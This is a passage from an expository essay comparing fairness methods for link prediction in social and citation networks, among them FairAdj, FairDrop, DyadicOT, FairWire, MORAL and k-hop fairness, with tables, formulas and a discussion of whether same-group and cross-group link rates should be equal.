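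Giving cross-group friends more weight moves the group means closer together until they cross. FairAdj can't help a woman who has only female friends, at least in the first layer of averaging, because it can only shift weight from one of those friends to another. Li and colleagues didn't allow it to add links because false ones could spread misleading information through the network.

The method performs best on UNC28. The gaps are in percentage points, and the last column is the difference in the share of true links the model misses.

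| Method | Link AUC | Parity gap | Gap among true links | Gap in missed links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary graph neural network | 0.876 | 2.24 | 1.50 | 7.62 |
| FairAdj, $T_2 = 5$ | 0.870 | 1.53 | 0.32 | 2.84 |
| FairAdj, $T_2 = 20$ | 0.870 | 1.57 | 0.34 | 2.76 |

FairAdj narrowed the parity gap and also reduced the gap among true links by almost four fifths, with very little loss of accuracy. FairWalk did not narrow the parity gap, which was 2.79 points, compared with 2.75 for node2vec. Li and colleagues also looked at the highest-scoring links, which matter most for recommendations. FairAdj put more cross-group links among them but recovered fewer of the true links.

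Other researchers have found a much larger loss of accuracy with FairAdj. *Drop Edges and Adapt* (Spinelli, Bianchini and Scardapane, 2023) reports that on the co-authorship network from *DeBayes*, FairAdj cut the parity gap from 38 points to 11, but link AUC fell from 0.863 to 0.570, not far above chance. UNC28 may be an easy case because it is only slightly homophilous.

FairAdj also doesn't scale well. The fairness phase scores all pairs of nodes at once, so the memory it needs grows with the square of the number of nodes. For a network of 67,797 people, the size of Dai and Wang's Pokec sample, the table of scores has 4.6 billion entries and takes up about 18 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Mattos and colleagues ran out of memory running FairAdj on two Pokec samples and on a credit network.

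### Removing links during training

FairDrop takes much less computation. At every pass through the training data, it copies the original graph and randomly drops links, more within groups than between them. It keeps a cross-group link with probability $\tfrac12+\delta$ and a same-group link with probability $\tfrac12-\delta$. The rule comes from a survey technique in which people answer a sensitive question partly at random, so that no single answer reveals the truth about them. FairDrop drops half of each kind of link when $\delta = 0$, and all same-group links but no cross-group links when $\delta = \tfrac12$.

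Spinelli and colleagues used $\delta = 0.25$ in all their main experiments, but the right value surely depends on the network. In Oklahoma97, the same-gender link rate is 1.73 times the cross-gender rate. A $\delta$ of about 0.13 would make the two rates equal, so 0.25 would make the cross-gender rate higher. In Li and colleagues' copy of the citation network Cora, papers on the same subject are linked nearly 20 times as often as papers on different subjects. Making those rates equal would require a $\delta$ of about 0.45, and at 0.25 the ratio would still be more than six.

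This might explain why FairDrop reduced the parity gap so little in its own paper. With a graph convolutional network, the gap fell from 53.5 to 52.9 points on Cora and from 43.9 to 42.5 on PubMed, and it stayed at 42.6 on Citeseer. Accuracy didn't suffer. On Cora, AUC rose from 0.880 to 0.901, but dropping half of all links without regard to group gave the same improvement. FairDrop's clearest advantage was speed. Training on Cora took 2 seconds, compared with 16 or 41 seconds for the two versions of FairAdj.

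*Drop Edges and Adapt* replaces the fixed rule with a learned one. It fine-tunes a graph neural network that can already predict links. A small second network, the sampler, takes the embeddings at both ends of each existing link and determines, with some added noise, whether to keep the link. The graph neural network then predicts links from the reduced graph. Both networks learn from the usual link loss plus a fairness penalty.

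The penalty is the covariance between a pair's score and an indicator that is 1 for same-group pairs and 0 for cross-group pairs. If a share $\pi$ of the pairs are same-group pairs, this works out as

$$\text{CovM} = \pi(1-\pi)\,\big|\bar s_{\text{same}}-\bar s_{\text{cross}}\big|,$$

where the two averages are the mean scores of each kind of pair. CovM is therefore just a rescaled gap in average scores. The formula in the paper sums over the graph's links, which would make it the gap among true links and not the parity gap.

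The paper also proposes a second penalty, CovG, which is meant to treat each group separately. It uses one indicator per group, which is 1 if at least one of the two nodes belongs to that group, and averages the covariances over the groups. One indicator is 1 for a same-group pair and two are 1 for a cross-group pair, so the sum of the indicators depends only on whether the pair is cross-group. CovG therefore equals CovM divided by the number of groups. Spinelli, Bianchini and Scardapane attribute CovG's slight advantage in their tests to its greater expressiveness. If their program follows the printed formula, the advantage must come from the different weight or from chance.

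Results varied widely between networks. On Citeseer, fine-tuning with CovM reduced the parity gap from 42.6 to 25.3 points and raised AUC from 0.867 to 0.882. In the co-authorship network, it reduced the gap from 38.2 to 23.7 with almost no loss of accuracy. On PubMed, the gap rose slightly, from 43.9 to 45.0. On Facebook, the only one of the five networks where the attribute was gender, the gap rose from 0.7 to 1.6 points, although the largest difference between pair types fell from 7.5 to 6.1.

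It isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from the fairness penalty. On Citeseer, fine-tuning with neither the sampler nor the penalty left a gap of 45.2 points. The penalty alone reduced it to 30.9, and the sampler alone reduced it to 29.3, even though the sampler was then trained without any reference to subjects. *Drop Edges and Adapt* doesn't explain this.

Kariotakis and Konar raise an objection to all methods that edit links. They argue that the same links carry information about both the task and the sensitive attribute, so an edit aimed at one also disturbs the other.

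### Repairing the data before training

DyadicOT, the method of Yang and colleagues, changes the data before they reach any model. The aim is for the predicted links to be fair whichever encoder and scorer someone uses later.

Yang and colleagues wanted same-group and cross-group pairs of nodes to have identical distributions, so that even the best classifier couldn't tell the two kinds apart. But repairing pairs one at a time leads to contradictions, because the pair (Anna, Beth) may require one change to Anna's data and the pair (Anna, Carl) a different one. They avoided this by repairing each node once, which works because invariance for pairs is equivalent to invariance for nodes. Their method therefore enforces the same condition as a node-level adversary, although it was designed for pairs.

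The repair treats each node as a row of numbers that holds its features and its links. It uses optimal transport to match the rows of one group to those of the other so that the total squared distance between matched rows is as small as possible. It then moves matched rows to a point between them. If the two groups are the same size and a woman with the value 1 is matched to a man with the value 3, both end up with 2. Afterwards the two groups have the same distribution of rows.

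That doesn't quite guarantee the same distribution of embeddings. Yang and colleagues assume that any encoder will give identical embeddings to two nodes with identical features and links. This assumption fails for node2vec, which they use in their experiments, because node2vec gives each node its own random starting vector.

On Cora, debiasing reduced a probe's accuracy in guessing a paper's subject from 0.834 to 0.172, close to the 0.143 expected from random guessing among seven subjects. The rate of predicted links for cross-subject pairs was 27% of the rate for same-subject pairs before debiasing and 84% after. Hiding the attribute from single nodes therefore made the links much fairer, as theory predicts. The remaining gap could reflect what the embeddings still revealed or how the test pairs were chosen. However, link-prediction accuracy fell sharply, from 0.829 to 0.614. If half of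 the test pairs were links, as is usual, the model lost two thirds of its advantage over guessing. On Citeseer, link-prediction accuracy fell from 0.820 to 0.585, and the ratio of the two rates rose from 0.37 to 0.65.

### Penalising unequal scores

The remaining method leaves the data alone and acts on the scores. Kose and Shen add a term to the link loss that compares, for each group, the scores inside the group with the scores between that group and everyone else. If group $k$ has $n_k$ of the $N$ nodes, and $s(u,v)$ is the predicted probability of a link, the FairWire penalty is

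$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fair}}=\sum_k\left|\frac{\sum_{u\in k,\,v\in k}s(u,v)}{n_k}-\frac{\sum_{u\in k,\,v\notin k}s(u,v)}{N-n_k}\right|.$$

Over the whole graph, each term equals $n_k$ times the difference between two average scores. To save computation, Kose and Shen calculate the terms on small batches of nodes rather than on all pairs at once.

The FairWire penalty has a separate term for each group, so it captures differences that a same-or-different label would miss. Suppose there are 50 women and 50 men, and the average score is 0.2 for two women, 0.6 for two men and 0.4 for a woman and a man. The same-gender average is also 0.4, so the dyadic parity gap is zero, but the FairWire penalty is 50 × 0.2 + 50 × 0.2 = 20. With two groups, the penalty is zero only when all three averages are equal.

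Kose and Shen's comparison with a node-level adversary also included FairDrop and FairAdj. The gaps are in percentage points.

| Method | Cora: AUC | Cora: parity gap | Cora: gap among true links | Citeseer: AUC | Citeseer: parity gap | Citeseer: gap among true links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.944 | 27.0 | 9.1 | 0.962 | 27.4 | 7.4 |
| Node-level adversary | 0.878 | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.935 | 14.0 | 6.5 |
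| FairDrop | 0.941 | 7.9 | 4.1 | 0.959 | 13.8 | 5.6 |
| FairAdj | 0.820 | 14.8 | 7.4 | 0.848 | 16.0 | 5.9 |
| FairWire penalty | 0.922 | 4.8 | 2.1 | 0.960 | 8.6 | 1.3 |

The penalty produced the smallest gaps on both networks and kept most of the accuracy. It was also far more consistent across data splits. On Citeseer, the standard deviation of its parity gap was 0.8 points, compared with 6.2 for FairDrop, 10.4 for the adversary and 11.9 for FairAdj. FairDrop did much better here than in its own paper, possibly because Kose and Shen used a stronger setting, so the earlier results may understate its effectiveness.

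The penalty was less effective on the two networks of Amazon products. At the stronger of the two weights Kose and Shen report, the parity gap fell from 32.7 to 24.6 points for photo products and from 23.7 to 15.4 for computer products. AUC fell by about 0.02 in both. Among true links, the gap for computer products fell from 5.5 points to 0.2. None of the four is a friendship network, so we can't tell from these results how well the penalty works for gender, where the gaps are much smaller to begin with.

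The FairWire penalty also equalises only averages over the pairs the program calculates it on. For the one-number embeddings of the two schools, it would be essentially zero unless the program calculated it on schoolmates only. So, like a pair-level adversary, the penalty can correct suggestions among friends of friends only if it is calculated on those pairs.

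## What can equal rates for same-group and cross-group links hide?

A dyadic parity gap of zero means only that the average rates for same-group and cross-group pairs match. If a minority makes up 20% of a site's members, 64% of all pairs consist of two majority members, 4% of two minority members, and 32% are mixed. If the site suggests 2% of the mixed pairs, 2.125% of the majority pairs, and none of the minority pairs, it still suggests exactly 2% of same-group pairs, so the gap is zero.

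Mattos and colleagues' first objection to dyadic parity is that it ignores how same-group links are divided between the groups. Their toy network has 3 same-group and 11 cross-group pairs that could still form links. When ten links are predicted, the split closest to parity is 2 of the 3 same-group pairs and 8 of the 11 cross-group pairs, or rates of 0.67 and 0.73. The gap is 0.06 whether both same-group links go to one group or each group gets one.

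The subgroup gap, which keeps the three pair types separate, would reveal the problem in both examples, but not whether the suggestions are correct. The ICLR Blog Track commentary points to a criterion called sufficiency, which Li and colleagues apparently didn't explore. It requires that among pairs with the same score, same-group and cross-group pairs are equally likely to be real links. In the made-up network of four women and four men, four extra wrong predictions closed the parity gap. After that change, all six same-gender suggestions are correct, but only one of the eight mixed ones is.

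### The top of a ranking

A small difference in average probability can matter a lot among the highest-scoring pairs, which are the only ones members see. Suppose raw scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for cross-group pairs and 0.1 for same-group pairs. After a sigmoid converts the scores to probabilities, the averages differ by only about 0.02. But if the site suggests pairs with a raw score above 3.09, it suggests 1 in 1,000 cross-group pairs and 1.4 in 1,000 same-group pairs.

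The ratio grows as the site becomes more selective. A site that shows each of its million members ten people picks about 1 pair in 50,000. At that cutoff, it picks same-group pairs about 1.5 times as often as cross-group pairs.

Even if both means are 0, same-group pairs pass the cutoff of 3.09 about 2.5 times as often as cross-group pairs when their scores have a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1. A penalty on the difference between average raw scores would not correct this, because that difference is already 0.

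To account for position, Mattos and colleagues use a measure called NDKL (normalised discounted KL-divergence), which Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi introduced in 2019 for ranking search results. It compares the mix of pair types near the top of a list with a target mix $\pi$, which Mattos and colleagues set to the mix among the graph's existing links. If $\hat\pi_{k,j}$ is the share of type $j$ among the first $k$ pairs, then

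$$\text{NDKL}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{\log_2(k+1)}\sum_j \hat\pi_{k,j}\,\ln\frac{\hat\pi_{k,j}}{\pi_j}.$$

The inner sum is the KL-divergence, which is zero when the first $k$ pairs match the target exactly. The outer sum averages these divergences over all positions, with more weight on early ones, and $Z$ is the sum of the weights.

For example, suppose half of a network's links are 0-0, a quarter are 0-1 and a quarter are 1-1. The table shows two orderings of the same four suggestions.

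| Position | Weight | First order | Divergence | Second order | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0-0 | 0.69 | 0-0 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0-1 | 0.35 | 0-0 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1-1 | 0.06 | 0-1 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0-0 | 0.00 | 1-1 | 0.00 |

The first order has an NDKL of 0.37 and the second 0.50. A measure that ignores order would treat them alike.

No order of these four pairs can bring the NDKL below 0.37, because the first pair alone can't match a mix of three types. In a list of 1,000 pairs, the first few positions matter much less. A list of that length drawn at random in the target proportions and left in random order would have an NDKL of about 0.02, or less if one type dominated.

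### One predictor for each pair type

Mattos and colleagues also propose a method, MORAL, that builds a ranking with a low NDKL. It trains three link predictors, one each on 0-0, 0-1 and 1-1 links. Each predictor sorts the candidates of its own type by score. MORAL then merges the three lists from the top down. At each position, it picks the type that would bring the mix closest to the target and takes the highest-scoring remaining candidate of that type. In the example above, this produces the first order (or an equally good one with 0-1 and 1-1 swapped).

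The scores determine which pair represents a type, but not which type comes next. So unless one of the lists runs out, MORAL's NDKL depends only on the target and the length of the ranking, and it would be just as low if all three predictors were useless. MORAL also needs the group of every candidate, which is the information a node-level adversary is meant to remove from the embeddings.

Mattos and colleagues compared MORAL with other methods on six networks. The table shows the NDKL of the top 1,000 pairs for four of the methods. The columns marked "rerun" come from a later reproduction by Oldenburg and colleagues.

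| Network | Graphair | UGE | FairWalk | FairWalk, rerun | MORAL | MORAL, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Credit | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| German | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| NBA | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Pokec-n | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Pokec-z | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

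In the original tests, MORAL had the lowest NDKL on every network and usually lost little accuracy. On Credit, the top 1,000 pairs from MORAL, Graphair and UGE were all real links. On NBA, a network of basketball players on Twitter, 80% of MORAL's top pairs were real links, compared with 69% for Graphair and 58% for UGE. FairLP reached 86% on NBA, but its NDKL was 0.20.

The most striking NDKL scores are 0.67 for Graphair and 0.80 for UGE on Credit, where the sensitive attribute is age. About 86% of the links there join two people from one age group, 2% join two people from the other, and 12% are cross-group. A list containing only the most common type would score only 0.15. So if the published formula produced these scores, Graphair and UGE must have put too many links of the other two types at the top. For example, a list with 60% cross-group pairs and 40% of the most common type would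 score 0.66. NDKL penalises any departure from the target, including one that favours cross-group links.

Graphair's score on Credit also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.22 over three runs. On Pokec-z, its score averaged 0.26 with a standard deviation of 0.25.

Mattos and colleagues argue that parity is a poor measure because Graphair has a parity gap of 0.00 on Credit despite its high NDKL. The arithmetic above shows that their general point is right, but this comparison is unreliable because of the coding error in their parity measure.

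### What the reproduction corrected

Oldenburg and colleagues published their reproduction in August 2026. Besides the parity gap computed from only one endpoint's attribute, they found other problems in the released program:

- It computed the target mix from the groups of single nodes, not from the types of pairs.
- MORAL's merging step used raw counts where the method calls for proportions.
- It contained no code for NDKL or for splitting the data. The code for NDKL that Mattos and colleagues later supplied differed from the published formula.

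The sensitive attribute for the two Pokec networks was also unclear, since the paper and program alternated between gender and region. Mattos and colleagues list only 5% of Pokec links as cross-group, which fits region. Oldenburg and colleagues used gender, which makes about 55% of the links cross-group, so the old and new Pokec results in the table probably describe different attributes.

After correcting the program, Oldenburg and colleagues concluded that the paper's three main claims held: dyadic parity can hide differences between pair types, NDKL detects them, and MORAL reduces them with little loss of accuracy.

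The first two claims hardly needed an experiment, and the one Oldenburg and colleagues ran is weaker evidence than it appears. They varied the balance between 0-0 and 1-1 pairs in the rankings and found that NDKL changed a lot while the parity gap barely changed. But their parity gap compares the average scores of same-group and cross-group pairs already in the top $K$. If the top 1,000 contained 999 same-group pairs and one cross-group pair, all with a score of 0.99, this gap would be zero. It can therefore miss a severe bias even between same-group and cross-group pairs, which the usual parity gap over all candidates would detect.

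For the third claim, Oldenburg and colleagues reran MORAL against three baselines, none of which is adversarial. FairAdj and FairWalk change how a model learns from the graph, while DetConstSort reorders a finished ranking so that every type gets its share as the list grows. They didn't rerun Graphair or UGE, so the 0.67 and 0.80 on Credit still come only from the original program.

The baselines did much better in the reproduction. All of DetConstSort's top 1,000 pairs on Credit were real links, whereas none were in the original tests, which is far worse than chance. FairAdj's share of real links on German, a network of credit applicants, rose from 54% to 99%. All three baselines now had NDKLs between 0.01 and 0.04.

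MORAL still had the lowest NDKL or tied for it, but there was little bias left to remove. Oldenburg and colleagues had sampled non-links in the same proportions of pair types as the real links, so the candidates already matched the target before ranking. A random order of such candidates would score about 0.02, so FairWalk's 0.02 to 0.03 is close to chance. MORAL's three predictors averaged 0.020 when their scores alone determined the order, and merging by type lowered this to 0.007.

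MORAL has a clearer advantage on a second measure, attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF). AWRF computes one overall mix, giving early positions more weight, and sums its absolute differences from the target. In the four-pair example, it is 0.12 for the first order and 0.27 for the second. On both Pokec networks, DetConstSort scored about 0.12, well above the roughly 0.04 expected from a random order, while MORAL scored 0.002 or less. So MORAL's advantage isn't specific to NDKL, although both measures use the target that MORAL was built to match.

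MORAL becomes cumbersome with more groups. Oldenburg and colleagues divided the people in a version of the Credit data into up to ten age groups. Ten groups give 55 pair types, so MORAL needs 55 predictors. At least 97% of the top pairs were still real links, but NDKL and AWRF rose steadily with the number of types. Part of the rise in NDKL comes from the measure itself, because the first few positions of a ranking can't include all 55 types.

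### Which members get the cross-group links

NDKL and the parity gap both pool results across the whole network, so they can't show who receives the cross-group suggestions. A site could give all of them to people who already have mixed circles of friends. Training a model for both accuracy and parity favors this outcome, because cross-group links are easiest to predict where many already exist.

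Marey and colleagues raised this problem in *k-hop Fairness* in March 2026. In their example, a tight cluster of blue nodes connects to a mixed cluster of blue and red nodes. New links between blue and red nodes inside the mixed cluster would improve dyadic parity, but blue nodes in the tight cluster would remain cut off from red ones.

Their alternative is the separate gap at each distance $k$ described earlier. Let $\phi^{(k)}_{a\to s}$, the exposure of group $a$ to group $s$, be the average score that members of $a$ get with people $k$ links away, counting scores with anyone outside $s$ as zero. The gap is the largest difference between two groups' exposure to the same group:

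$$NF^{(k)}=\max_s\max_{a\neq b}\big|\phi^{(k)}_{a\to s}-\phi^{(k)}_{b\to s}\big|.$$

Suppose 60% of every woman's friends of friends are women, compared with 30% of every man's. If a model gives all these pairs a score of 0.5, exposure to women is 0.30 for women and 0.15 for men, a gap of 0.15. To close this gap and the equal gap in exposure to men, the model would have to score woman-man pairs twice as high as woman-woman pairs and 1.75 times as high as man-man pairs. This requires more than treating pairs equally, because the scores have to compensate for the different mix of women and men among each group's friends of friends.

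The same formula can describe the graph itself if $\phi$ measures the share of each group among the people at distance $k$. Marey and colleagues use it to distinguish networks that have the same number of links of each type. In one toy graph, a blue node and a red node are linked, and each also has equal numbers of blue and red neighbours. In another, the two central nodes are also linked, but each one's other neighbours all share its colour, and each of those neighbours is linked to one more node of the opposite colour. Both graphs have the same number of links of every type, and hence the same homophily. But in large versions of the first graph, the gap is close to zero at every distance. In large versions of the second, it approaches 0.5 at one link and 1 at three links, because almost everyone three links away from a node has the opposite colour.

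Marey and colleagues adjust the scores of pairs at one chosen distance after training to reduce the gap in a model's predictions. On their Pokec sample, where the attribute is region, the adjustment lowered node2vec's gap for pairs two links apart from 0.26 to 0.06, while the AUC for predicting links fell only from 0.79 to 0.77. On a network of political blogs, it lowered a graph neural network's gap for pairs four links apart from 0.22 to 0.04, but the dyadic parity gap rose from 0.20 to 0.25. Adjusting pairs two links apart badly reduced accuracy on the blog network.

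The biggest reductions were at a distance of one link, where the gap on the blogs fell from 0.56 to 0.10 with no loss of accuracy. These reductions are less impressive than they seem, because people one link apart are already connected, so the site has no reason to suggest them to each other.

It is also hard to tell in advance which methods will suit a network. In *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily*, titled *TopoFair* in its February 2026 version, Marey and colleagues tested six fairness methods, including MORAL and the pair-level adversary FLIP, on 256 artificial graphs for each of three settings. Every node received ten suggestions.

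The ranking of the methods depended on the kind of graph. On graphs modelled on political blogs, FLIP, MORAL and DeBayes were both more accurate and closer to parity than methods based on random walks. On graphs modelled on friendships, FLIP was among the fairest methods but lost accuracy. On co-authorship graphs, only DeBayes clearly narrowed both the parity gap and the gap among true links. MORAL lost accuracy there, and Marey and colleagues attribute this to each of its predictors learning from only some of the links.

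Fairness also varied far more from graph to graph than accuracy did. To see whether homophily explained this, Marey and colleagues ranked the graphs on each measure, subtracted the part of each rank that homophily predicted, and correlated the remainders. Parity was still worse on graphs with other inequalities between the groups, such as one group holding more of the well-connected positions. The same inequality went with a smaller gap among true links for some methods and a larger one for others. A good result on one network is therefore weak evidence that a method will do well on another, even if the two are equally homophilous.

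### Should the rates be equal at all?

NDKL and dyadic parity have different targets, and in a homophilous network no ranking can fully meet both. In the made-up network of four women and four men, 4 of the 12 true links are mixed, so NDKL's target is 33% mixed links. But 16 of the 28 possible pairs are mixed, so predicting links at equal rates would make 57% of the predictions mixed. A list that met parity for every pair type would have a KL-divergence of 0.13 from NDKL's target, the same as Graphair's NDKL on Facebook in the original tests.

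Oldenburg and colleagues state that NDKL's target can stop a recommender from amplifying a network's segregation but doesn't correct segregation that already exists. If only 5% of links cross between two regions because people were once kept apart, a site that keeps cross-region suggestions at 5% gets a perfect score. MORAL doesn't require this target. A site could instead set the target to each type's share of all possible pairs, which would make parity the goal.

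The case for going beyond the existing mix is strongest when links bring opportunities, because preserving the mix would also preserve the disadvantage some groups face. Mattos and colleagues argue that closed networks of men pass on more job leads and higher-status contacts than the networks of women and minorities do. They cite 2009 work by McDonald, Lin and Ao, in which white women received 33% fewer job leads on average in some models. The ICLR Blog Track commentary gives an example in which David clicks on an advertisement for a software job, and the site shows it to people it expects to be connected to him. If the site predicts links mainly between men, Adam will see the job and Sophia won't.

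The same commentary also makes the main argument against parity. Many LGBTQIA+, Black, Latine and Indigenous people rely on safe spaces online, and suggestions that lead them to hostile users or news sources can cause serious psychological harm and violate their privacy. Some people who feel isolated offline also go online to find others who share their identity. A rule that stops a site from favouring same-group links disadvantages these users.

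I think this objection applies more strongly to exact invariance than to dyadic parity. In the opening example, minority pairs make up only about 6% of same-group pairs, so the site could suggest 4% of them, twice the rate for mixed pairs, and still meet dyadic parity by suggesting 1.875% of majority pairs. Because dyadic parity averages over both kinds of same-group pair, it can hide neglect of the minority, but it also allows the site to help minority members find one another. Exactly invariant embeddings prevent both if the site scores all pairs from the embeddings alone. On average, only 20% of a minority member's suggestions would then be from the minority, however much that person wanted to meet others in the group.

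Measuring each pair type separately would at least show which of these a site is doing, but it requires knowing people's groups. The commentary points out that sites often don't know attributes such as disability or queerness, that disclosing them can be dangerous, and that a person's identity can change. MORAL needs a fixed label for every candidate, so it is least practical for some of the people the commentary focuses on most.

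A site could instead give members a setting that ignores gender, as Bose and Hamilton proposed. Someone looking for job contacts could turn it on, and someone looking for people like themselves could leave it off. A link between two members is harder to handle than one between a member and a film, because only one of the two members may have turned the setting on.
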